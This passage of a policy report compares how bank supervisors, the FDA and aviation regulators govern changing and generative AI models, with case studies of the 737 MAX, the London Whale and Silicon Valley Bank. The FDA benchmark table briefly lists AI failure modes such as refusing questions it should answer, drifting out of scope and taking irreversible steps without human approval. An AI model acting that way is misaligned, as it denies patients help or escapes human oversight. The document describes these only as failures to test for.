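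In Britain and Canada, banks set their own thresholds for when a retrained model needs review, so a bank that wants to avoid reviews can set its threshold high. A supervisor will notice only by asking to see the threshold and comparing it with those of other banks. Supervisors are well placed to do that because they visit many banks with similar models. OSFI could publish the range of thresholds it finds after 2027 without naming any banks, which would be more informative than the current guideline.

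### Has the doctrine for banks changed?

Supervisors still do not approve ordinary models, and they have never had to approve changes to them. SR 11-7 called for banks to validate material changes themselves. The American agencies now leave more of that to each bank's judgement, while Canada's OSFI expects the bank to approve any change internally before it goes live.

US supervisors now expect a bank to hold less evidence (b) than they did, and no longer expect a yearly review or a side-by-side test of old and new versions. Supervisors in Canada and Singapore now expect more than they did. They have extended existing ideas about model risk to systems that learn, which this report calls absorption.

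The American agencies already bore the burden of proof (c) when they wanted to stop a practice, and their August rule made it heavier. Learning systems were not the reason, and the rule applies to every kind of banking practice. The agencies did cite advances in modelling when they revised the guidance in April, along with supervisory experience and industry feedback. In announcing the August rule, the OCC (2026) said that examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about "policies, process, documentation", which make up most of model risk management.

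## What have the agencies done about generative and agentic AI?

The FDA's change plans and a bank's validation of its loan model both require stating in advance what a model is for, then testing it against that statement. This is difficult for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to open-ended input, and harder still for agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

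The agencies responded quite differently in 2026. The three American banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their new guidance on models, and one later gave its examiners a separate framework for them. The FDA asked the public whether it should test generative devices roughly the way doctors are tested.

### Why the earlier additions fit badly

A company might build an assistant that talks to patients between appointments and advises them whether to see a doctor. The company would build it on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained and sells access to.

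The X-ray classifier accepts only films, but the assistant accepts whatever a patient types. If the right advice depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has a fever or takes blood thinners, there are more than a million combinations, even before counting different wordings. A computer could run them all within days, but a doctor who spent two minutes grading each answer would need about 17 working years. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's conclusion that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

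The assistant also does many things, so a single pass mark can hide a weakness. It could score 95 per cent on a 1,000-question test while getting 20 of the 40 questions about drug doses wrong. Device law adds to the difficulty by tying review to an intended use, which is hard to state for a product that will discuss almost anything. Britain's medicines regulator has run a simulation on intended purpose in its AI Airlock, a sandbox where it works with companies on how existing device rules apply to their AI products.

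Unlike a locked classifier, a generative model may also give different answers to the same question. If the assistant gives dangerous advice on 2 per cent of its attempts at a particular question, a tester who asks once has a 98 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. By the rule used earlier for flight hours, the tester needs about 150 attempts without dangerous advice to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 2 per cent for that question alone.

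The last difficulty is that the device maker may not control the model. A change plan works for the classifier because its maker decides when to retrain it. The company behind the assistant's foundation model can update it on its own schedule, perhaps for reasons unrelated to medicine. The assistant may then behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing.

### A discussion paper, with the law left open

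The FDA's device centre asked for comments on how to regulate generative devices in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it issued as a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose any change of policy. The agency also leaves open whether the approaches in the paper fall within its existing legal powers or would need new ones.

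Many companies had expected draft guidance. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA took years to get from its 2019 paper on adaptive algorithms to its main guidance, and that it made policy in the meantime by deciding individual cases, including the first change plans in 2020.

There are few such cases yet for generative AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, cites UpDoc, a system that uses a language model and was cleared by the FDA in December 2025. The FDA may not count UpDoc as a generative device because, according to Innolitics, its language model conducts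 the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical content.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA proposes to place each function of a device on a grid, according to how independently the function acts and how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. The least independent functions offer information without pointing to any action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. Functions at the next level steer the user towards an action, those above them act under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent act alone.

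Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the assistant only gives information. Among functions that act on their own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke.

The FDA intends to judge a function by what it actually does, so a maker could not move it down the grid by adding "talk to your doctor". It would look at whole conversations, because a chat that starts with general information can end with an instruction. It may also rate functions for patients as more consequential than the same functions for clinicians, since patients are less able to spot a mistake.

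The grid resembles the one in the FDA's draft advice on drug submissions, which combines a model's influence with the consequence of a wrong decision. Covington notes the resemblance and points out that the FDA does not explain which generative functions are medical devices, how positions on the grid relate to the three legal classes of device, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. A company could therefore agree with the FDA about where its assistant falls on the grid and still not know what study to run.

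### Examining a device like a clinician

The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to evaluating medical AI, and cites several recent proposals along these lines. The idea is similar to how medical boards test doctors on a sample of knowledge and skills, rather than on every case they might see, before the doctors practise under supervision. The FDA's approach would evaluate the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, not the foundation model on its own.

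The first stage is benchmarking, which means testing the device on large sets of cases outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA suggests, and a maker would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk.

| What the FDA would probe | An example of failure |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Reassuring a patient whose symptoms are getting worse, or sending everyone to hospital |
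| Staying within scope | Drifting into other tasks during a long chat, or refusing questions it should answer |
| Admitting uncertainty | Sounding confident about outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Missing a harmful combination of drugs |
| Gathering information | Settling on a diagnosis before asking enough questions |
| Handling numbers | Getting a dose wrong for a patient's weight or kidney function |
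| Communication | Using language that the patient cannot follow |
| Reliability | Changing its answer when the user rewords the question |
| Performance across groups | Doing worse with some dialects or levels of literacy |
| Acting as an agent | Taking an irreversible step without a human check |

The maker would set its methods and pass marks beforehand, and independent experts would grade the answers. The FDA recognises that public benchmarks are a weak basis for such a test. The questions may have been in the foundation model's training data, and a benchmark on which every model scores almost perfectly no longer separates good devices from mediocre ones.

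The grader may be a language model if it is as independent of the maker and the model's developer as a human grader would have to be. This would save doctors a great deal of time, but the grader would need to be very accurate. Suppose the assistant is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the grader correctly marks 95 per cent of both right and wrong answers. The grader will then report an error rate of about 6.8 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of the answers it flags will be correct. Doctors would have to regrade a sample to correct the figure. If the grader and the assistant share a foundation model, they may also share misconceptions, and the reported rate could then be too low.

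The second stage, clinical confirmation, covers what benchmarks miss, such as how real patients describe their symptoms. The FDA lists five methods in order of rigour. A maker could run the device on records of past patients, use it in a clinic with its outputs hidden from staff, test it with actors trained to play patients, have clinicians judge its handling of real cases, or carry out a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial. Not every device would need a prospective study.

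Both stages require a standard of comparison. The FDA suggests comparing a device with either a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or "a median clinician in practice", in a passage quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The two standards can give different results. If the median doctor agrees with the panel on 85 cases in 100 and the assistant agrees on 88, the assistant does better than the doctor but still disagrees with the panel on 12. The choice between generalists and specialists could matter as much, and the FDA raises that question but doesn't settle it.

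### Less proof before release, more checking after

The FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if its maker monitors it closely after release. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift. The FDA asks whether AI supervisors could do some of this work.

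Innolitics' author, who helps companies get devices cleared and has proposed this trade to the FDA since 2024, argues that a premarket study measures one version at one moment, while monitoring finds failures that no such study could predict. That is partly right. Suppose the assistant holds a million conversations a year and gives dangerous advice in one in 10,000. A premarket study of 3,000 conversations would miss the problem about three times in four. But clinicians who then reviewed a random 1 per cent of real conversations would find only about one of the 100 dangerous ones each year. They would do better to review the same number of conversations that mention warning signs such as chest pain. If these made up a tenth of the total and contained nearly all the dangerous advice, the clinicians would find about ten dangerous conversations, though only after patients had received the advice.

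The FDA has considered this kind of trade before. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, cites existing FDA guidance under which data collected after release can make up for some doubts about effectiveness, though in the experience of Lenz's firm the agency has been reluctant to accept this. Lenz also argues that pass marks should come from a statement of what the device has to achieve, and that the FDA's paper does not discuss how a maker would write one for a product whose outputs vary.

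### Other companies' models and agents

A device maker often can't describe the foundation model it uses to the FDA, because the model's developer keeps the details secret. The FDA proposes a voluntary master file, which the developer would submit in confidence and device makers could cite with the developer's permission. The file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, and the developer's promises to give notice of updates. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

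A lawyer told MedTech Dive that drug regulation has a similar arrangement, which lets the maker of a gel capsule describe the capsule's ingredients to the FDA without revealing them to the drug company. A capsule's formula seldom changes, but a developer may update a model several times a year. A master file will help most if it commits the developer to keep old versions available or to warn customers well before an update. The FDA concedes that developers have little incentive to disclose, and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

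Device makers could also protect themselves by contract, or by rerunning their benchmarks every night to detect unannounced changes. A nightly test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty would produce about 18 false alarms a year, so the maker would need a second, more careful test before withdrawing the assistant from patients.

For agentic systems, the FDA proposes only the extra benchmark element, not a separate framework, and asks whether they need more oversight. The benchmark covers whether an agent notices when a tool has failed and stops for human approval before it does something irreversible. Both matter because errors accumulate. If its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82 per cent of the time.

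### What the commenters disagreed about

The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report by a professional society for regulatory specialists. One dispute is over the word "competency." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports rigorous testing in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but objects to any suggestion that a system has general, human-like competence. It wants each device tested on the specific tasks in its intended use, with a statement of where the device is unreliable.

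The Chamber also supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but warns against a "de facto new classification system" that would override the legal classes. It asks for objective criteria for placing a device on the grid, but also for no abrupt lines between categories, because makers would design their products to fall just below a line. These requests are in tension, since a clear criterion creates a boundary. The FDA could ease the tension by increasing its demands gradually across the grid.

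Another dispute is over what the FDA should compare a device with. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a telemedicine lobby group wants the comparison to be the care that patients would realistically get without the device. In a rural area, that may be a wait of several months. Suppose doctors recognise 90% of the urgent cases they see, but only 60 of every 100 urgent patients can see one in time. Doctors then catch 54 cases, and an assistant that recognises 80 of the 100 is a large improvement. In a city where everyone sees a doctor promptly, the same assistant would do harm if it replaced the visit. A device that the FDA authorises on the rural comparison would therefore need an intended use that rules out replacing prompt visits to a doctor, and hospitals under pressure to cut costs might not respect that limit.

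*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The FDA already puts the burden of proof on the device maker, so the groups are largely asking about responsibility after a device reaches the market. A maker is better equipped than a clinic to run benchmarks, but only the clinic can see whether its staff have stopped checking what an AI assistant tells patients.

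After an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024, the device industry's lobby, AdvaMed, argued that the agency already had enough power, while the American College of Radiology said the FDA needed to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). When the FDA separately asked how to monitor AI devices in real use, patients wanted stronger reporting and device companies again preferred the existing rules, Healthcare Dive reported.

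Most health conversations with AI may fall outside this debate. The FDA's powers depend on intended use, so its rules may not cover a general chatbot that millions of people consult about their symptoms, even though they would cover a less capable product sold for that purpose. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of companions and chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

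### Bank supervisors leave generative AI out, then return to it

In April 2026, the banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their SR 26-2 guidance in a footnote. They also promised a request for information on how banks use AI, which seems not to have appeared by early December. The guidance therefore gives banks detailed advice on validating a credit score but doesn't cover a chatbot that explains the score to customers.

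On 4 November the OCC then acted on its own, publishing *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, with a framework for its examiners. The title uses the federal government's new term for AI, which comes from an executive order of that autumn and does not imply superhuman ability. The OCC explains in a footnote that SR 26-2's principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is mainly for generative and agentic models.

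The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six headings. Two of the components appear under two headings each.

| Heading | What it is about | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | How to prevent unsafe or unauthorised actions | Human control, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
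| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Governance, human control, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank detects failures and recovers | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit |

Model risk management is now one of sixteen components, seven months after the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on it. The OCC calls this component an extension of existing practice.

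The OCC also gives examiners an illustrative way to sort systems into risk tiers, based on the consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication is not a factor. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with permission to initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This is a sensible departure from SR 26-2, under which software that follows fixed rules may not count as a model.

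A hypothetical bank uses an agent to handle disputed card charges. If the agent drafts replies for staff, a mistake does little harm. If a person must approve each refund, the bank has a "human in the loop". If the agent pays refunds itself while someone watches the totals, that person is only "on the loop" and may notice a fault late. With 20,000 claims a day, an average refund of $100 and one wrong refund in 50, the bank loses $40,000 a day, and the watcher has to notice a 2 per cent change in a total that varies daily anyway.

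Examiners "should not treat SI as a separate and distinct risk category", and a bank need not set a separate risk appetite for it. The OCC reasons that AI adds to risks banks already manage, such as fraud, bad loans and breaches of consumer law. This avoids a parallel bureaucracy, and a wrong refund is an operational loss whatever caused it. But if a bank uses one foundation model for refunds, fraud alerts and loan files, a bad update from the vendor could damage all three on the same day, and each department would record only its own share of the losses. The OCC hopes the framework will help identify such connections, but it does not require anyone to add up the combined risk.

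The framework's demands are also mild. The OCC says controls "could" increase with the consequences of failure and describes its tiers as illustrative. The new definition of an unsafe or unsound practice took effect two days before the framework came out. Under that definition, an examiner at a large bank would find it as hard to call the refund agent's faults material harm as the loan model's errors, since the faults would cost about $15 million a year.

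The OCC intends to update the framework regularly as the technology changes. It used AI to help prepare the framework, which presumably makes frequent updates easier, and had a person review, edit and approve it.

### What leaving a technology out means

EASA has also deferred generative AI, leaving it out of its draft rules on trained models, and European drug inspectors have proposed to keep it out of critical manufacturing. These exclusions resemble the banking agencies' footnote but have nearly the opposite effect. Aircraft need prior approval, so a technology without an accepted method of assurance is mostly kept out of them. Ordinary bank models don't need prior approval, so until November national banks could use generative AI under their general duty to operate safely, with less specific advice than they had for a spreadsheet that estimates loan losses.

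Makers of generative medical devices have to wait for the FDA or negotiate with it case by case. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that many companies are staying in areas that don't trigger device rules, such as administrative tools. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. The delay keeps untested diagnostic products away from patients, but it also shifts investment to products that don't go through device review.

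The OCC's approach supplements existing practice, so its examiners can use it immediately, and those who already know how to review a vendor contract or an audit trail need little new training. The OCC has not had to decide how good an agent must be. The FDA is trying to answer that question with its competency assessment, so its paper could matter more than the OCC's bulletin even though it has less official standing.

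### Would a competency test change the doctrine?

The FDA would still approve a finished device, and the master file would not make the foundation model something the agency approves. The FDA restates in the paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

Commentators disagree about whether the evidence requirements (b) are changing. Covington concludes that the FDA does not intend a separate standard of evidence for generative devices. Lenz regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes a shift in how the agency evaluates devices before they reach the market.

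Lenz is right if the FDA would treat a pass on chest pain as support only for using the assistant on chest pain. If good results on a sample of conditions would also support its use for untested conditions, the FDA would be accepting a kind of evidence that it has not relied on for diagnostic software. The comparison with doctors suggests the second reading, but the comparison is weakest on this point. An examiner can assume that a doctor who handles difficult cases well will also manage easy ones, because doctors share a long training and a human understanding of illness. But a language model can fail on an easy question after succeeding on a hard one. The reliability tests would catch some of these gaps, and the Chamber's demand for evidence on each task is a reasonable safeguard against the rest.

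The FDA could take the rule on changes (d) further. It now asks what to do when a maker cannot fully specify its modifications in advance, as a change plan requires, and suggests that a modified device could repeat the benchmarks it passed before release. If passing again were enough, the maker could replace the foundation model itself without a new submission. The FDA would in effect be approving any later version that met the same standard of performance, which is a much larger step than approving a list of changes. The FDA has not proposed this, and it would probably first need to decide whether section 515C allows a plan with so little detail.

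Accepting more uncertainty before release would lighten the maker's burden of proof (c), because the FDA would have to find out through monitoring that a device should not have been on sale. Lenz thinks that the ideas for testing before release fit existing procedures but that those for monitoring may need new legal powers. Some lawyers go further and question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

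Congress changed (d) for medical devices in 2022, and EASA's learning assurance would change (b) for trained software in aircraft, so a competency test would not by itself be the first real change of doctrine. Combining the test with looser rules on updates and lighter proof before sale would be the larger departure. The FDA is already trying out lighter proof before sale on a small scale. According to MedTech Dive, its TEMPO pilot lets companies collect real-world data on digital health products without first obtaining authorisation, and one participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

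## Do these arrangements catch failures?

Generative devices are too new to have much of a record, so the evidence on whether regulators catch failures comes from older AI devices and from two cases without AI, an aircraft and a bank model that failed after being changed.

The FDA last updated its public list of AI-enabled devices on 4 September 2026 (*CDRH New*, 2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries, of which the FDA authorised 335 in 2025 and 181 in the first half of 2026. It authorised 42 in the two decades to 2015. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it partly by searching public summaries for AI terms. The FDA also sometimes adds older devices later. MedTech Dive counted 331 for 2025 from the March version.

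### How many devices have a change plan?

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked up every AI device that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4 per cent) had an authorised change control plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of 168 devices from 2024, and IntuitionLabs cites an industry count of 30 out of 295 for 2025. Those add up to 58 plans in two years, more than the 43 reported for all three, so the counts can't all be right.

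*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026, identified 34 radiology devices with plans. For nine of them, the FDA's database did not match the agency's published summary of the decision. Even by the highest count of plans, five in six new devices have none.

Most of the planned changes in the radiology review were to retrain on new data, support more equipment, or optimise the algorithm. The reviewers scored each public summary from 0 to 8 for completeness, and the average was 5. None of the summaries gave a drift threshold that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain one, since the FDA sees much more than it publishes, but a hospital can't tell from the summary how far accuracy would have to fall before the maker acted.

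One published example of a plan in use is for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on data from patients not used in training. It also had to do no worse than the previous version, within a margin, in subgroups of patients. The fixed targets guard against a gradual decline over many updates. This is how a plan ought to work, but nobody appears to have published how many updates makers have released under their plans, or how many failed.

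### What makers show before clearance

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results, and 3 had a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, but only 3 of those had registered trials, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

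These figures are less alarming than they sound, because a maker can often get 510(k) clearance with a test on stored images and no registered trial. Such a test can measure fairly well how many collapsed lungs a classifier finds, but it provides little evidence about whether radiologists act on the flags or whether patients do better. The research team told AuntMinnie that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", because the agency also receives reports that clinicians can't see.

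### Recalls

A device recall can be a correction, such as a software patch or a new warning, and the device often stays in use. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a large study in which researchers matched 950 AI devices, authorised up to November 2024, with the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

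*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. Makers recalled 43 of them, or 4.8 per cent, after a median of 15 months. The recall rate was 2.6 per cent for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8 per cent for devices without one, and 7.2 per cent for devices whose public record didn't show whether there was one.

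That threefold gap shrinks after adjustment for other differences between the devices. Devices with missing information on clinical studies then had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues treated a factor as raising the risk if the model gave that at least an 80 per cent probability, which is a lenient test. The result is weak support for the sensible idea that better-tested devices fail less often.

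The physical form of the device mattered more. Makers recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1 per cent of software-only devices. A scanner with AI inside has many more parts that can break, so some of these recalls probably had nothing to do with a trained model. Radiology Business' *Fewer than 30% of FDA-cleared AI devices share key safety, adverse event* describes an older study of 691 devices authorised up to July 2023, which complicates this a little. According to IntuitionLabs, 5.8 per cent of the devices in that study were recalled, mostly because of software defects. Those defects could be ordinary bugs as easily as errors in what a model had learned.

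Ren and colleagues also searched for warnings about the same devices in the FDA's database of adverse event reports and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found none in either source for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled. The search by product name may have missed some reports, and a recall without any reports may mean that the maker found and fixed the fault before anyone complained, as it should.

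Drift is even less likely to be reported. At the hospital where the X-ray classifier's sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, there are about 100 collapsed lungs a year, so the classifier now misses ten more of them annually, less than one a month. Each new miss looks like the earlier ones, and a radiologist who reads the film anyway may catch it without thinking of the software as faulty. Even if somebody filed a report, the coding scheme that Ren and colleagues used has 27 top-level categories of device problem, and none is specific to a gradual loss of accuracy. So there is no reliable count of authorised devices that have drifted.

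### What review stops

Failures that never reach a patient are rarely made public, but the FDA disclosed some evidence of them in April 2026. Harrison.ai had petitioned it to exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions, and the FDA refused. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency examined every clearance over several years for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. It found that it had put every submission on hold at some point, partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers had already won clearance for a similar device.

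This is the best available evidence that review before sale has some effect. It does not show that the FDA kept dangerous products off the market, because a deficiency might mean only that the maker tested a good classifier on too few cases. The FDA was also defending its own procedure. A fairer test would compare how the devices performed before and after the makers answered the FDA's questions, but the FDA would have to publish both sets of results.

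The petition argued that radiologists would easily notice a change in a device that affected its safety. The FDA disagreed, since doctors often don't learn a patient's true condition until after a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, they may need a biopsy to tell a correct flag from a false one. The agency also cited the limits of monitoring after release, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. That argument weighs equally against change plans, under which makers release new versions that the FDA hasn't reviewed. The exemption may still be open, as the FDA's log lists another Federal Register notice on it for 16 September.

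### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Nothing on the 737 MAX learned from data, and its flight-control software followed its requirements. The failure was in how Boeing and the FAA handled changes to an already approved design.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 through an amended type certificate, an approval of changes to an existing design. The original 737 dated from 1967. Parts affected by a change must generally meet current requirements, while unaffected parts can stay under older ones, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove their compliance again. Boeing also had a strong reason to keep the differences small because it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training.

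The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, that tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose back down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. At first, MCAS could act only at high speed and under high g-forces, and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, without the g-force condition, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS used one sensor at a time and could move the tail repeatedly.

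Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise it and react within a few seconds. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the faulty sensor also set off other alarms that Boeing's tests had not included.

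The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing did not send certification documents describing the expanded MCAS to the FAA. FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. The training officials had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Delegation made such gaps easier to miss. Company employees do much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf because the agency has never had enough engineers to do it all. According to the inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of Boeing's 87 certification plans for the MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing's own reviewers could therefore approve individual pieces of work without anyone outside the company reassessing what MCAS as a whole could now do.

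Monitoring after approval caught the problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Two crashes in under a million flights put the MAX roughly a thousand times over the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

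Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Under the act, an aircraft maker must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the crew, and must report later design changes that would materially alter what it submitted. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react. The act also requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and bars their managers from interfering with them.

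Congress kept amended certificates but told the FAA to reconsider the rule behind them with foreign authorities. The act mostly changes who must know about a modification and who may approve it. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the act reported a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior managers and other staff, so the culture the act was meant to correct had not disappeared after three years.

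### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. Other traders nicknamed the man behind the positions the London Whale because his trades were so large. The bank had a risk limit that should have restrained him, but it replaced the model used to measure risk against that limit.

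The limit was on value at risk, in this case the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in twenty. In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. JPMorgan temporarily raised the limit, then switched the office to a new model at the end of the month. For 27 January, the old model estimated the office's value at risk at $132 million, and the new one estimated it at $66 million for the same positions. The lower estimate gave the traders room to add to those positions, and they did so.

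JPMorgan's own investigation, published in 2013, found that the employee who built the model had never built one of this kind before. The model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula measured the change in a rate by dividing by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. If a rate rises from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, the correct calculation gives 0.2/2.1, or about 9.5 per cent, while dividing by the sum gives 0.2/4.2, or about 4.8 per cent. The error halved the apparent volatility of the rates, which made the portfolio look safer.

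JPMorgan's model reviewers were separate from the trading office, as American supervisors had recommended in guidance nine months earlier. They felt pressure to finish quickly, accepted limited testing against past results, and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the model's spreadsheets, which it never did. The reviewers were formally independent but had too little influence to challenge the model effectively. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

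The new model removed the warning that was hardest to ignore. But a correct model would not have made the positions profitable, and managers also ignored other limits that the office breached more than 300 times in four months. A Senate investigation found that JPMorgan had told the OCC the new model would lower the figure, and that the OCC didn't follow up. JPMorgan later paid about $920 million in penalties to American and British regulators.

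### What examiners find in bank models

Examiners' findings are confidential by law, so outsiders mostly learn about them after a bank fails. The Federal Reserve published an unusually frank review after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. In 2022 the bank's model showed that changes in interest rates could reduce its earnings by more than its limits allowed. The bank lowered the measured risk by changing the model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, and left its investments mostly unchanged. Examiners issued a finding on its interest-rate modelling in November 2022, four months before the collapse. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

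Here the examiners spotted the weak model, but too late and with too little force to change what the bank did. This is also a single case, and a biased one, because a finding that led a bank to repair its model in time would still be confidential.

Reporting from 2026 describes what supervisors ask banks about AI, not what they find. Anand, Seers and Wilkes of Reuters (2026) write in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three leading American regulators are asking banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they use Chinese technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, now have a shared set of questions, document requests and risk tiers. If those agencies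 recorded the answers in the same form, they could publish how many banks were using an unvalidated model without naming any of them.

### Kept out, or untested?

No continuously learning device, aircraft system or drug-factory model is known to have caused a disaster. One explanation is that regulators have allowed hardly any into use. When the FDA finalised its guidance on change plans in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that all the AI devices on the American market were locked. In Europe, the cost of having updates assessed often leads makers to sell a static model, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*. EASA's draft rules exclude learning in flight.

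Defenders of the present arrangements can fairly call this a success, because review before sale exists to keep out products whose makers can't yet show that they are safe, and the FDA's holds suggest that makers often submit inadequate tests. But exclusion also does harm that nobody records. A locked classifier that has lost a tenth of its sensitivity keeps missing patients whom a retrained version might have found. The European Commission has proposed adding change plans to its device regulation partly to reduce that problem.

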